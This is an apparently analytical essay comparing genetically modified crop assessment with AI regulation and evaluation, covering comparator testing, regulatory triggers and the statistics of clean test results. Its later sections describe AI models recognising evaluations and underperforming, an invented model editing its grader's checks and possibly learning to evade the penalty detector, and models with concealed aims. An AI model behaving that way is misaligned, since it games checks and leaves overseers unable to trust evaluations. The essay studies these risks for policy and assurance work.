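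Suppose a developer measures the protein in a new herbicide-tolerant maize. The new maize averages 10.4 grams per 100 grams of dry grain and its comparator averages 10.0. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.4-gram difference runs from 0.2 to 0.6, which excludes zero, so the difference is statistically significant. Six commercial varieties in the same trial average 8.8, 9.4, 9.9, 10.3, 10.8 and 11.4 grams. Their mean is 10.1 and their standard deviation about 0.94, so limits set two standard deviations either side of the mean run from about 8.2 to 12.0. (The EU's formula is more elaborate.) The confidence interval for the new maize's own average runs from 10.0 to 10.8, well inside those limits, so the trial shows equivalence. The new maize contains more protein than its comparator, but switching between commercial varieties can change the protein content by more.

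A careless trial could give the same averages with much wider intervals. The difference from the comparator could then be anything from −2.0 to 2.8 grams, so it would not be statistically significant. A developer who reported only the difference test would benefit from poor data. But the new maize's average could be anywhere from 8.0 to 12.8 grams, a range that extends beyond the limits, so the trial would fail to show equivalence. Before the EU adopted equivalence testing, most applications to it relied on difference tests, supplemented by informal comparisons with the range found in commercial varieties.

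Failure to show equivalence is not evidence of harm, however. Chen and Kishino used ordinary Japanese rice to try a stricter test of whether nearly the whole range of one crop lies within the range of another. With 18 samples from Kyushu and 120 from the rest of Japan, they could not show that the protein content of Kyushu rice fell within the range found elsewhere.

### What the comparisons have found

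Kleter and colleagues collected the results from opinions that the European Food Safety Authority issued between 2017 and 2021. For a maize called 4114, the developer made 142 comparisons and found 68 significant differences from the comparator. Chance alone would produce about seven at the usual 5% threshold, so most of the differences were probably real. Yet every substance tested was within, or more likely than not within, the limits set by the reference varieties. An oilseed rape called 73496 had 109 significant differences in 206 comparisons. It fell short of equivalence to the reference varieties on 11, seven of which also differed significantly from the comparator. The authority examines such cases individually and has often concluded that a change was too small to matter, given what the substance does.

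Kleter and colleagues think regulators could therefore drop the difference test and its comparator, and rely on the reference varieties. That would make trials cheaper, but assessors would lose some evidence. A significant difference from a near-identical plant suggests that the modification changed something, even if the result is within the normal range.

Rod Herman of Dow AgroSciences and William Price, a retired official of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reviewed twenty years of evidence on the composition of modified crops. They found the crops substantially equivalent to conventional ones in 148 American approvals and 189 Japanese submissions, according to *GM Crop Safety Analysis* (2013), published by ISAAA, a group that promotes agricultural biotechnology. They also drew on more than 80 published studies, and argued that genetic modification disturbs a crop's composition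 less than conventional breeding does. In their view, regulators may no longer have good reason to require these comparisons. Herman's employer sold modified seed, and developers normally run the trials themselves, but the finding is consistent across many crops and two regulators.

A committee of the US National Academies, which had no product to defend, reached a similar conclusion in its 2016 report *Genetically Engineered Crops*. After examining about 900 publications, it found no substantiated evidence that foods from engineered crops were less safe than other foods. Some differences in composition were statistically significant, but the committee judged that they fell within the range of conventional varieties. It also compared long-term disease trends in the United States and Canada with those in the United Kingdom and western Europe, where people ate far less engineered food. It found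 no sign of harm, though this comparison would easily miss a small effect.

These studies have rarely, if ever, given regulators a reason to reject a crop. Ladics, Bartholomaeus and colleagues (2015), several of whom worked for seed companies, reported in *Genetic basis and detection of unintended effects in genetically modified crop plants* that no modified plant had been refused approval because of an unintended effect. Unintended harm may be rare, or the tests may be too weak to find it.

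A less obvious explanation is that developers discard most of the bad plants before a regulator sees them. To insert a gene, they usually grow plant tissue in a dish, which itself causes mutations. Ladics and colleagues cite engineered barley lines whose yield was on average 31% below normal. After breeders crossed such lines once with ordinary barley, the average loss was 6%. Developers also reject plants in which the new gene went in more than once, interrupted an existing gene or brought unwanted DNA with it. The record therefore shows that the plants companies choose to submit are usually sound. It is much weaker evidence of how often the process goes wrong, or of what would happen if developers stopped screening.

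### The 1999 critique

Erik Millstone, Eric Brunner and Sue Mayer attacked the whole approach in *Nature* in October 1999. They mainly argued that nobody can reliably predict a food's toxicity from its chemical composition, according to edie's *gm update food safety tests misguided say scientists*. They called substantial equivalence "pseudo-scientific" and wanted regulators to require biological, toxicological and immunological tests instead. Radford (1999) reported in the *Guardian* that they also thought Monsanto's herbicide-tolerant soybean had undergone too few tests, and that the new gene and the herbicide might together make the plant toxic.

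The replies were fierce. Miller (1999), a former FDA official, thought the critics had misunderstood regulatory shorthand that nobody had offered as a scientific principle. Steve Taylor, who chaired an international panel on the safety of these foods, objected that regulators already required extensive toxicological testing (Porter, 1999, *Need for Testing of Bioengineered Foods Debated*). For the soybean, the evidence included tests of whether digestion would destroy the added enzyme and a study in which mice ate it. Derek Burke, who had chaired the British government's advisory committee on novel foods, pointed out that 300 million Americans were eating such food with no sign of a problem. But nobody was tracking who ate what, so only a severe or unusual illness would have stood out.

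The plant scientists Anthony Trewavas and Christopher Leaver made the better argument that the critics' reasoning applied equally to every new conventional variety, each of which would need testing with every pesticide, disease and growing condition. "We would be drowning in toxicity tests," they wrote. This is a good reason to treat modified and conventional crops alike, but it doesn't show that composition predicts toxicity in either.

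The defenders were right that assessments included more than chemistry, but much of the extra testing concerned the protein the developer had deliberately added. Assessors still relied heavily on the list of substances to detect unplanned changes elsewhere in the plant, so the critics' main argument still applies to those changes. The rules on herbicides have also changed in the direction the critics wanted. Under the 2003 Codex guideline, assessors should consider testing the crop after spraying, and European trials of herbicide-tolerant crops commonly include both sprayed and unsprayed plants.

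### Measuring more substances

One response to the critics is to measure far more than the standard list. Laboratories can now profile thousands of proteins or metabolites (the small molecules a cell makes and uses) without deciding beforehand which ones matter. *Metabolomics of Genetically Modified Crops* (Simó, Ibáñez and colleagues, 2014) reports the argument that a fixed list is biased and may miss unforeseen changes.

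Regulators had accepted NK603, a Monsanto maize that tolerates glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup, as substantially equivalent on the basis of its nutrients. *An integrated multi-omics analysis of the NK603 Roundup-tolerant GM maize* (Mesnage, Agapito-Tenfen and colleagues, 2016) challenged that decision using protein and metabolite profiling. The researchers compared kernels from sprayed and unsprayed NK603 plants with kernels from a near-isogenic maize over two growing seasons. In the unsprayed NK603, they found altered levels of 117 proteins and 91 metabolites. Levels of the metabolite cadaverine were 28 times as high, and those of a related metabolite, putrescine, were 2.7 times as high. Spraying made much less difference, changing one protein and 31 metabolites. The researchers concluded that NK603 and its comparator are not substantially equivalent.

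That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports, because the experiment included no commercial reference varieties. In the invented example above, this would be like finding the extra 0.4 grams of protein but not comparing it with the range among commercial varieties. Mesnage and colleagues acknowledge that most researchers in the field dismiss such differences as biologically unimportant because they fall within the variation among conventional varieties and growing conditions. They reply that this variation can hide the effect of the modification, so they compared two closely related plants from the same place. Their design suits the narrower question of whether the modification had an effect, but they accept that establishing the full range of effects would require trials in other environments.

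Even if the modification caused the increase, the increase would not necessarily be harmful. Cadaverine and related compounds can be protective or toxic depending on the context. Microbes also produce cadaverine when they break down grain, so infection or poor storage is another possible cause. A 28-fold increase is large enough to justify a follow-up study that includes reference varieties and measures toxicity. The original study is not enough to determine whether the maize is safe to eat.

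Ladics and colleagues object to profiling in general. They want assessors to start with a specific way a crop might cause harm and collect only data to test it, because a changed metabolite means little without a hypothesis. NK603 is a good example, because databases had no description for 50 of the 117 altered proteins. But assessors who test only for specific harms will miss any that nobody has thought of. Profiling is more useful for deciding what to investigate next than for deciding whether a crop is safe.

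### Four cases

The large reviews mostly cover crops that turned out to be fine. Four products with known or suspected faults give a better idea of which checks work, although only one was an engineered crop and two were not crops.

**Brazil-nut soybean.** In the early 1990s the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred added a Brazil-nut gene to soybeans to make them more nutritious as animal feed. The gene's protein is rich in methionine, an amino acid that soybeans lack. Because some people are allergic to Brazil nuts, the company asked allergy researchers to investigate. Julie Nordlee and colleagues published the results in 1996 as *Identification of a Brazil-Nut Allergen in Transgenic Soybeans*. Antibodies in blood serum from eight of nine people with the allergy bound to the protein. Skin-prick tests on three people were positive for the engineered soybean and negative for the ordinary one. Pioneer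 abandoned the plant before it reached the market.

A comparison of nutrients would not have revealed the allergen. The researchers knew which allergy to test for because they knew where the gene came from, so they used a fact about the process to choose a test of the product. Under the Codex guideline, assessors should now presume that a gene from an allergenic source encodes an allergen until evidence shows otherwise. The guideline also cites expert advice that testers need serum from at least eight allergic people to be 99% certain that a protein is not a major allergen. If half of all allergic people react to a protein, the chance that eight chosen at random all fail to react is 1 in 256. This calculation applies only if the people tested have the relevant allergy.

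The US Department of Agriculture and Pennsylvania State University released the Lenape potato in 1967 for making crisps. They had bred it conventionally, with a wild potato among its ancestors. A. Zitnak and G. R. Johnston reported in 1970 that it was high in glycoalkaloids, which in excess can cause stomach illness and, in severe cases, paralysis or death. Its tubers contained around 30 milligrams per 100 grams, above the customary safety limit of 20. Its sponsors withdrew it.

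A simple test, now on the OECD's potato list, revealed the problem with Lenape. Nobody had been required to run it before the release, and most conventional varieties still wouldn't have to undergo it. The National Academies noted in 2004 that new varieties made without gene transfer rarely undergo toxicological assessment. The FDA tried to regulate the composition of conventional crops in the early 1970s, but the rules proved impractical and unenforceable, according to *Safe composition levels of transgenic crops assessed via a clinical medicine model*. Lenape therefore supports the product test itself and is an argument for requiring it for more varieties.

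A more recent potato study shows that even the right measurement can mislead if the accepted range is too wide. In *Nutritional and anti-nutritional compositional analysis of transgenic potatoes with late blight resistance*, Moyo, Magembe and colleagues (2024) found that one of their engineered lines had significantly more ash, vitamin C and glycoalkaloids than its comparator. They accepted all three results because the values were within the range in the published literature. For glycoalkaloids, that range ran from 0.071 to 175 milligrams per 100 grams, wide enough that Lenape would have passed, although the same paper gives 10 milligrams as the top of the range that raises no safety concern. Because the published range includes unsafe potatoes, falling within it cannot show that a new potato is safe. There is no reason to think that the new potatoes are dangerous, and another engineered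 line averaged only 0.3 milligrams.

**L-tryptophan.** In 1989 more than 1,500 Americans developed eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome, a painful muscle and blood disorder, after taking supplements of the amino acid tryptophan. At least 37 of them died. Investigators traced most cases to one Japanese manufacturer, Showa Denko, which made tryptophan with engineered bacteria. The product was more than 98.5% pure, so testing its main ingredient would not have revealed a problem.

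Edward Belongia and colleagues investigated the outbreak in Minnesota and published their findings in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1990. Of 30 patients whose supplier they could identify, 29 had taken Showa Denko's tryptophan, compared with 21 of 35 users who had stayed well. Using chemical analysis, they found one trace contaminant in 9 of 12 retail lots that patients had used and in 3 of 11 that healthy people had used. Factory records showed that the company had introduced a new bacterial strain and reduced the amount of carbon powder it used to filter out impurities. Both changes were associated with the illness.

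The manufacturing records helped investigators narrow down the cause after people fell ill, but could not show which of the two changes was responsible, because the company had made both at around the same time. The cause is still in dispute. Some cases occurred before the new strain came into use, and other researchers have blamed different contaminants or high doses of tryptophan itself.

**Hornless cattle.** The American company Recombinetics used gene editing to give dairy cattle a natural variant that makes some beef breeds hornless. Daniel Carlson and colleagues described the calves in 2016 and reported no unintended edits. A plasmid, a ring of bacterial DNA, had carried the template for the new sequence into the cell. Alexis Norris and colleagues at the FDA later searched the calves' published genome data and found the plasmid, which included antibiotic resistance genes, at the edited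 site, along with an extra copy of the template. They published their findings in 2020 in *Template plasmid integration in germline genome-edited cattle*.

The product data already contained the evidence, but the developers had checked for edits at unintended places in the genome and not for the plasmid. The FDA scientists could look for it because they knew the editing process had used a plasmid. Crop developers routinely make a similar check. The cattle looked exactly as their developers intended, and observing them would not have revealed the extra DNA. A study of one bull's six calves found them healthy, although some had inherited the bacterial DNA, so the failure to detect it caused no known harm.

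### What comparison testing depends on

Comparison testing needs a comparator that people have good reason to trust. For crops, that trust is based more on the species than on the particular plant in the trial. The European Food Safety Authority accepts this basis for crops such as wheat, potato and maize, because farmers may replace their varieties every two or three years, too soon for any one variety to establish a history of safe use. The comparator also has to resemble the new plant closely. According to *Complexity Meets Risk* (2025), European environmental assessments of classical modified crops assume that the new trait is the only difference between the two. This assumption is reasonable for a maize with one added protein, but harder to defend for a plant with many edited genes. If a developer cannot identify a suitable conventional counterpart, EU law requires the product to be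 assessed as a novel food.

Assessors also need to know what to measure. Glycoalkaloids are on the list for potatoes because scientists already knew they were poisonous, but nobody had listed the tryptophan contaminant or the cattle plasmid. Knowing the process can help assessors decide what to add, as it did for the soybean. Profiling extends the list to substances nobody thought of, but it does not show which of them are dangerous.

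Finally, the product must not respond to being tested. A potato's chemistry does not depend on whether it will be tested or eaten, so a sample from a representative trial is good evidence about the potatoes that people will eat. Potatoes may make more glycoalkaloids under stress, which is one reason for running trials at many sites. Crop regulators have never needed a way to check that a product is unaffected by testing, but this is the condition most in doubt for an AI model that can recognise a test.

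## Whether the comparison with crops holds for AI

Several writers on AI law already use the regulation of genetically modified organisms as evidence, but they draw opposite lessons from it. Bristows' *Can AI regulators learn from the life sciences?* (2021), by two lawyers, presents the EU's directives as a mistake to avoid. Yusoff's *Regulating High-Risk Technologies* presents Australia's gene technology law as a model to follow. The analogy is good evidence only if AI models resemble crops in whatever made the crop rules succeed or fail. The resemblance could be close enough to help decide what should trigger regulation, but too loose to justify testing models the way regulators test crops.

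### Uses, products, inputs or companies

One school wants to regulate what people do with AI. In *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out that the same general-purpose model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and screen job applicants, and that each use can cause different harms. These uses share mostly technical features, such as the model's size, which reveal little about any particular harm. The researchers would therefore base rules on applications and their consequences. They would accept rules triggered by technical features only if regulating use would be impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rules' benefits outweigh their harms.

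Hidden misalignment is a good candidate for that exception. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a model acquires dangerous tendencies during training and that its users can do little to detect them. A rule addressed to users makes little sense if the model might defraud them. Use-based rules can also cover too much. *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, published in 2024 in Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, discusses an EU ban on most AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or school. OpenAI's GPT-4o could guess a person's mood through a phone camera, so the ban might have covered an ordinary chatbot. At the time, Ball preferred general laws against conduct such as fraud, whatever tool the offender used.

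Others would treat the model as a product that needs approval before sale. The best argument for this in the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) is that a drug company has to produce evidence before it can sell a drug, whereas a rich technology company can treat a later fine as a routine cost. Without an approval requirement, a developer may have little reason to pay for research into hidden misalignment when that research could delay its own release. But requiring approval helps only if the regulator knows what evidence to demand.

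In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht argues for regulating inputs rather than products. By inputs, Leicht means the companies that build AI and control over data, computing power and models. The abilities that make a model a good tutor for children may also let it help a criminal, and product rules that address one harm at a time give regulators no way to weigh that harm against the benefits. Leicht adds that autonomous agents make it harder to trace an outcome back to a developer's decision, and that product rules don't cover models a company uses only internally. This argument doesn't settle whether an assessor should read the reward code.

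Computing power was once an especially useful input to watch. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could roughly predict how capable a company's next model would be from the chips and energy the company used. Newer training methods have weakened that link. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. It almost certainly used less training compute than the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that year.

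Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore base the trigger for regulation on the company, for example on whether it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A covered company might have to disclose regularly any dangerous new tendencies it had found in models it was training, storing or using. Regulating the company avoids having to decide when an altered model counts as a new one, and it covers risks outside the model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems. They concede that a spending trigger would miss smaller companies if dangerous capabilities became cheap. They also leave open how strict the requirements should be, so their main proposal is about which companies to regulate rather than what evidence those companies must provide.

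### Who uses the crop comparison

Neither Leicht nor Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with crops. Leicht discusses cars, e-cigarettes and smartphones. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a comparison with banks, because a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drug already on the market rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does. They also object to a "procrustean, model-based mold" for AI rules. Tagliabue, on the other side of the debate, used the same image against process-based rules for crops.

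Wang and colleagues argue that a rule tied to one technique encourages companies to switch to another. They say the EU's crop law targeted gene transfer, so seed producers turned to mutagenesis, which may be at least as risky. The history only partly supports this, because mutagenesis was already an old practice when the EU exempted it. Still, an AI developer could switch training methods if a rule named a particular one. Bristows concludes from the same law that governments should not regulate a technology too early. Both arguments concern what should trigger regulation, not what evidence regulators should use.

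Yusoff, whose main subject is AI in healthcare, makes the most detailed comparison. Australia's Gene Technology Act 2000 prohibits all work with genetically modified organisms, including laboratory research, unless it falls into a permitted category. Yusoff calls this a process trigger. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, uses what Yusoff calls a product trigger, because it applies only when a system is about to enter the market. Yusoff favours the Australian approach because it can catch risks nobody has foreseen. Powles and Yusoff made the case to a wider audience in *Australia has led the way regulating gene technology for over 20 years*.

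This contrast combines two separate choices: which fact triggers the law and how early the law applies. A legislature could apply a trait-based trigger in the laboratory, or a technique-based trigger only at the point of sale. The AI Act also has a process-based trigger. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Act's safety duties for the most capable general-purpose models depend on training compute.

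Yusoff's point about timing still matters. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most advanced systems to be used first inside the companies that build them, where a model with concealed aims could help develop its successors. A review at the point of sale would come too late to prevent that. Stix and colleagues look to biological agents, pesticides and new chemicals for guidance, because they consider these closest to AI in how fast and irreversibly harm can spread.

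### Comparing a new model with an old one

Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023) calls agriculture an interesting precedent and asks how anyone would begin to classify and test algorithms the way regulators classify and test foods. Regulators assessed modified crops by comparing the new plant with a familiar one. The obvious AI equivalent is to compare a new model with an earlier one.

The EU already does a version of this. Its *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, lets a company classify a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, based partly on comparable benchmark scores. The company then doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model. It may not need an independent outside evaluation either, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

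But an earlier model is a much weaker comparator than a conventional potato. People have eaten potatoes for centuries, whereas an AI model may have been in use for only a few months. Wide use in those months would probably expose a common fault, but not one that appears only in rare, high-stakes situations. If the developer trained the old and new models with the same flawed reward, both may have the same fault, and comparing them would not reveal it. Developers also release frontier models largely because the new models can do things earlier ones could not, and an earlier model provides no baseline for those abilities.

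Repeated comparisons can also hide a gradual decline. Suppose a regulator accepts each new model if some harmful behaviour is at most 2% more frequent than in the previous model. After ten models, the behaviour could be 22% more frequent without any model failing the test. A fixed reference model would prevent this, but it would soon be too weak to be a useful comparison.

AI developers can, however, make a closer comparator than crop breeders can. They can copy a partly trained model exactly, continue training one copy with the old reward and the other with the new one, and compare the results. Training involves some randomness, so they would need several runs of each, but the two groups would otherwise differ only in the reward. Even near-isogenic plants are rarely so well matched. Repeating all of pretraining would be too expensive, but developers make many changes to rewards late in training,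 when repeating a run costs less. This method can isolate the effect of one change, but it cannot show that the original model was safe.

Crop assessors also have a list of substances to measure. AI assessors can design tests for some risks, such as help with hacking or biological weapons, because they know what harm they fear. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reports that safety benchmarks are still in development. Misalignment is especially hard to reduce to a list of things to measure. An assessor can count how often a model lies in staged situations, but nobody knows what rate of lying in a test predicts serious misconduct in real use. Wang and colleagues add that benchmark tasks often don't resemble the work people give to models, and that fine-tuning or a different prompt can markedly change the results.

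The comparison with crops is weakest on testing, because a model can behave differently when it is being tested and a crop can't. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* defines deception to include a model "detecting that it is being evaluated and under-performing". Frontier models already recognise many tests. Training may make this problem worse. If a developer finds bad behaviour in a test and trains against it, the model may lose the tendency or learn to show it only in other situations, and its test score improves either way.

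AI assessors do have some advantages over crop assessors:

- Every copy of a model has identical weights, whereas two potatoes from the same field can differ. The tools and instructions around the model may still vary.
- A crop trial takes a growing season, but an assessor can put the same question to a model thousands of times, restarting it each time so that it remembers nothing.
- A breeder who irradiates seeds cannot watch each mutation happen. An AI developer can record every reward and save copies of the model throughout training.

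Testers can copy a model exactly and repeat tests with little effort, which makes ordinary faults easier to find, but the model may still recognise that it is being tested. Training records are more useful for this problem, because the finished model cannot alter a securely stored record of its own training. But if the model had learned to recognise its training environment, it might have behaved well there too, and the record would show only the good behaviour.

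### A novel-trait trigger for AI

An AI version of Canada's novel-trait rule would apply to any model with a capability or tendency that previously assessed models lacked. The Joint Research Centre has proposed a similar "dual-trigger" framework that combines capability tests with safety benchmarks. A trigger of this kind could have covered o1-mini despite its low training compute.

Regulating AI by its traits, as Canada does with crops, would probably work best for capabilities, because developers want and advertise them. A seed company similarly knows that its canola tolerates a herbicide, because farmers buy it for that trait. Developers don't set out to sell misaligned models, so they may not know when a model is misaligned. If an AI law copied Canada's restriction to intentional traits, it would not cover accidental misalignment.

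Dropping that restriction would not solve the problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if finding a dangerous property brings a developer under regulation, the developer has a reason not to look for one. They also doubt that anyone can reliably identify such properties during training.

An invented example shows what a novel-trait trigger could miss. A developer has an approved model, A, and trains a new one, B, from the same pretrained network with the same amount of computing power. Both solve 71% of a set of programming tasks, lie in 2% of staged situations and refuse 98% of dangerous requests. Only the reward differs. Human raters scored A's programs, whereas an automatic grader rewards B if its programs pass a set of checks.

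| Trigger | Would it lead to a review of B? |
|---|---|
| Use | Only if someone uses B for a regulated purpose, such as hiring |
| Novel trait | No, because B has no new measured trait |
| Training compute | Yes if the total is above the threshold, but the new reward makes no difference |
| Developer's spending | The company is covered, but a review of B depends on what the company must disclose |
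| New training method | Yes |

Suppose an assessor does review B and finds in the training record that the reward code allowed B to edit the grader's checks. Halfway through training, B had done so in 6% of the attempts that earned a reward. The developer then added a penalty for any edits it detected, and the recorded rate fell almost to zero. B may have stopped cheating or learned to cheat in ways the detector misses, and its test scores are compatible with both explanations.

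The record is not enough to determine which is right, but it helps the assessor choose what to do next. The assessor could give B programming tasks with new opportunities to cheat, or ask the developer to retrain a copy from an earlier checkpoint with a grader the copy cannot alter. Similarly, researchers knew which allergy to test for in the Brazil-nut soybean because they knew where the gene came from.

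That is a strong argument for using training records as evidence, but a much weaker one for making every new reward trigger a review. Developers change rewards constantly, and most changes are probably harmless. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that the danger may come from certain forms of reinforcement learning, but expect legislators to struggle to identify them in advance. A law could avoid this problem by using a simpler trigger, such as the developer's spending, and requiring the review to include disclosure of any changes the developer has made to its rewards.

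### Drugs and biologics

Medicine may be a better guide than crops to when regulators need evidence about how a product is made. Regulators can learn a great deal about aspirin by testing the pill, though they still inspect the factory. Aspirin is a small molecule of 21 atoms, so a laboratory can determine its structure and measure its impurities. A company can usually win approval for a generic version of a small-molecule drug without repeating the original clinical trials.

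Biologics are medicines that come from living organisms or cells, such as vaccines and antibodies. An antibody has roughly 20,000 atoms, and the cells that make it attach sugars in patterns that can shift with temperature or nutrients. Laboratory analysis may not reveal every difference that matters to a patient, so regulators also closely control how biologics are made, and a common industry saying is that "the process is the product". The United States began licensing makers of vaccines and serums in 1902, after contaminated diphtheria antitoxin killed 13 children in St Louis. Carpenter and Ezell note in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that most other drugs did not need review before sale until the 1930s.

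A small change in how a drug is made can have serious effects, as happened with Eprex, a Johnson & Johnson treatment for anaemia. In 1998 the company changed the European version, replacing a protein that stabilised the drug with a synthetic ingredient. Over the next few years, more than a hundred patients developed antibodies that attacked both the drug and the natural hormone it copies, and they almost stopped making red blood cells. One explanation is that the new ingredient drew chemicals out of the syringes' rubber stoppers, though researchers have disputed the cause. Routine product tests had not predicted the reaction. Knowing what had changed in production helped investigators narrow down the possible causes.

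A frontier model is more like a biologic than like aspirin. Nobody can yet read its aims from its weights, and a change in training may have effects that standard tests miss. The history of biologics also suggests that the right balance of evidence can change. In 1996, as laboratory methods improved, the FDA began letting manufacturers change their process without new clinical trials if they could show that the product was still comparable. Since 2010, US law has allowed competitors to seek approval for close copies, called biosimilars, without access to the original maker's manufacturing records. Better ways to inspect the internals of AI models could similarly reduce the need for training records.

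However, manufacturing controls address a problem that AI developers do not have. They help to ensure that each new batch of a biologic matches the batches that patients received in clinical trials, whereas a developer can copy a model exactly. Developers need to establish that the original model is safe, and to establish that a drug is safe, regulators rely on clinical trials, which test the product. Biologics therefore support the idea that process evidence can reveal what product tests miss, but not that it can replace those tests.

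Approval works for drugs partly because of conditions that AI does not yet meet. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run tests, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. The regulator therefore needs to know what it is approving. A drug stays the same molecule after approval, but other companies can fine-tune an AI model or give it new tools. Regulators also know many of the ways a drug can cause harm, such as liver damage, and have established methods for measuring them. AI testers tend to look for failures they can already imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare adversarial testing of AI with the stress tests that financial institutions underwent before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

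Drug regulators sometimes accept a substitute measure, such as tumour growth, because waiting to see whether patients live longer would take years. Later studies can show whether the substitute predicts survival. AI test scores are also substitutes for what assessors want to know, but there are few records of serious misalignment to check them against.

The regulator must also be able to see what the company is doing. A company needs permission to test a new drug on people in the United States, whereas an AI developer can train and test a model privately and may not document everything it finds. Even drug companies do not always complete the studies they promise. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to further study. Delaying approval also offers less protection in AI. A rejected drug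 usually goes unused, but someone could steal an unapproved model, or its developer could use it internally.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open whether approval could work for AI. Drug approval took most of a century to develop, alongside advances in pharmacology and statistics, and they expect AI regulators to learn from experience too. The US government already has some of the power of an approval regulator. In August 2026, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* reported that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. Unlike a drug company, which knows what evidence it needs to win approval, an AI company that faces a veto without published criteria has a reason to please the government but little guidance on what to test or which training records to keep.

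## What behaviour tests and training records can prove in principle

An assessor can work out some limits of behavioural tests and training records without running experiments. For tests, this mostly means calculating how often a model could fail and still pass every test it was given.

### The arithmetic of clean test results

Suppose a model fails at a fraction *p* of its tasks and an assessor tests it on *n* independent tasks. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. An assessor who sees no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons whose patients had not yet suffered a particular complication. The rule works well for samples of more than 30.

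After 10,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. If people give the model a million similar tasks a day, up to 300 could still fail daily. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) says that engineers of critical systems sometimes need to show that a failure will happen less than once in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years on a single machine.

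Now suppose the model recognises 95% of the tests and behaves well in those. Only the other 500 runs show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, so the bound rises to 3/500, or 0.6%. The same million tasks could then include up to 6,000 failures. Because none of the runs failed, the assessor needs to know the recognition rate but not which tests the model recognised. If it recognised 99.9% of them, only ten runs would be informative, and the exact bound would be about 26%.

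Even these weaker bounds assume the runs are independent. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one of them well will probably handle the rest well. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 prompts count as only about 2,900 independent ones. Kaur describes this as an approximation.

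The tests must also resemble real use. Kaur points out that a clean result places no upper limit on failures in deployment without some assumption connecting the tests to real use. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. That comparison covers only ordinary use, and the test prompts may be closer to what attackers write.

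For hidden misalignment, the relevant runs are those in which the model had a chance to misbehave and did not recognise the test. If the 500 unrecognised tests were all routine bug fixes, and the 9,500 recognised ones included every opportunity to steal a password, the 0.6% bound would not apply to password theft. The scoring must also be able to detect the misconduct.

Dangerous tasks with several stages are a further difficulty because an agent can try again after failing. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a four-stage task in which an agent fails all ten of its tests at each stage. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, they calculate that it could make 169 attempts at individual stages before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If it keeps its progress, it could make only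 10. The calculation assumes that the agent is never more likely to succeed in real use than in the tests, which is false of an agent that deliberately underperforms when tested.

More tests can tighten a bound, but the number required grows quickly as the harm becomes rarer. If a model causes harm once in 10,000 prompts, Kaur calculates that an assessor needs 29,956 prompts to keep the chance of missing it below 5%. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined had 2,100. For the rarest harms, Kaur thinks assessors should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a way to decide when to stop testing, by continually updating an upper bound on the chance of a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. But it treats the test inputs as independent draws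 from a single distribution, so it does not solve the problem of a model that behaves differently after release.

### How much each result should change a belief

An assessor can use Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that a model is misaligned, which a bound on its failure rate does not directly give. The rule combines an initial estimate of that probability with how often sound and misaligned models would each produce the observed result. A result that both would produce equally often should not change the estimate.

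Suppose an assessor initially thinks a model has a 10% chance of hidden misalignment. Every sound model would pass a certain behavioural test, but so would 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, 900 sound and 90 misaligned ones would pass, so a model that passes still has a 90/990, or 9%, chance of being misaligned. Suppose also that reviewers find nothing suspicious in the training records of 90% of sound models and 30% of misaligned ones. Then 810 sound and 30 misaligned models would have clean records, so a clean record alone would reduce the chance of misalignment from 10% to 30/840, or 3.6%.

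| Result | Share of sound models | Share of misaligned models | Chance of misalignment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the test | 100% | 90% | 9.1% |
| Fails the test | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| Clean training record | 90% | 30% | 3.6% |
| Suspicious training record | 10% | 70% | 44% |
| Passes the test and has a clean record, if the two are independent | 90% | 27% | 3.2% |

In this example, a clean record is more informative than a suspicious one, and a failed test is more informative than a passed one. A suspicious record is a good reason to test the model further but a poor reason to reject it, because more than half the models with such records are sound. In practice, a failed test would not be conclusive either, since sound models sometimes misunderstand a task.

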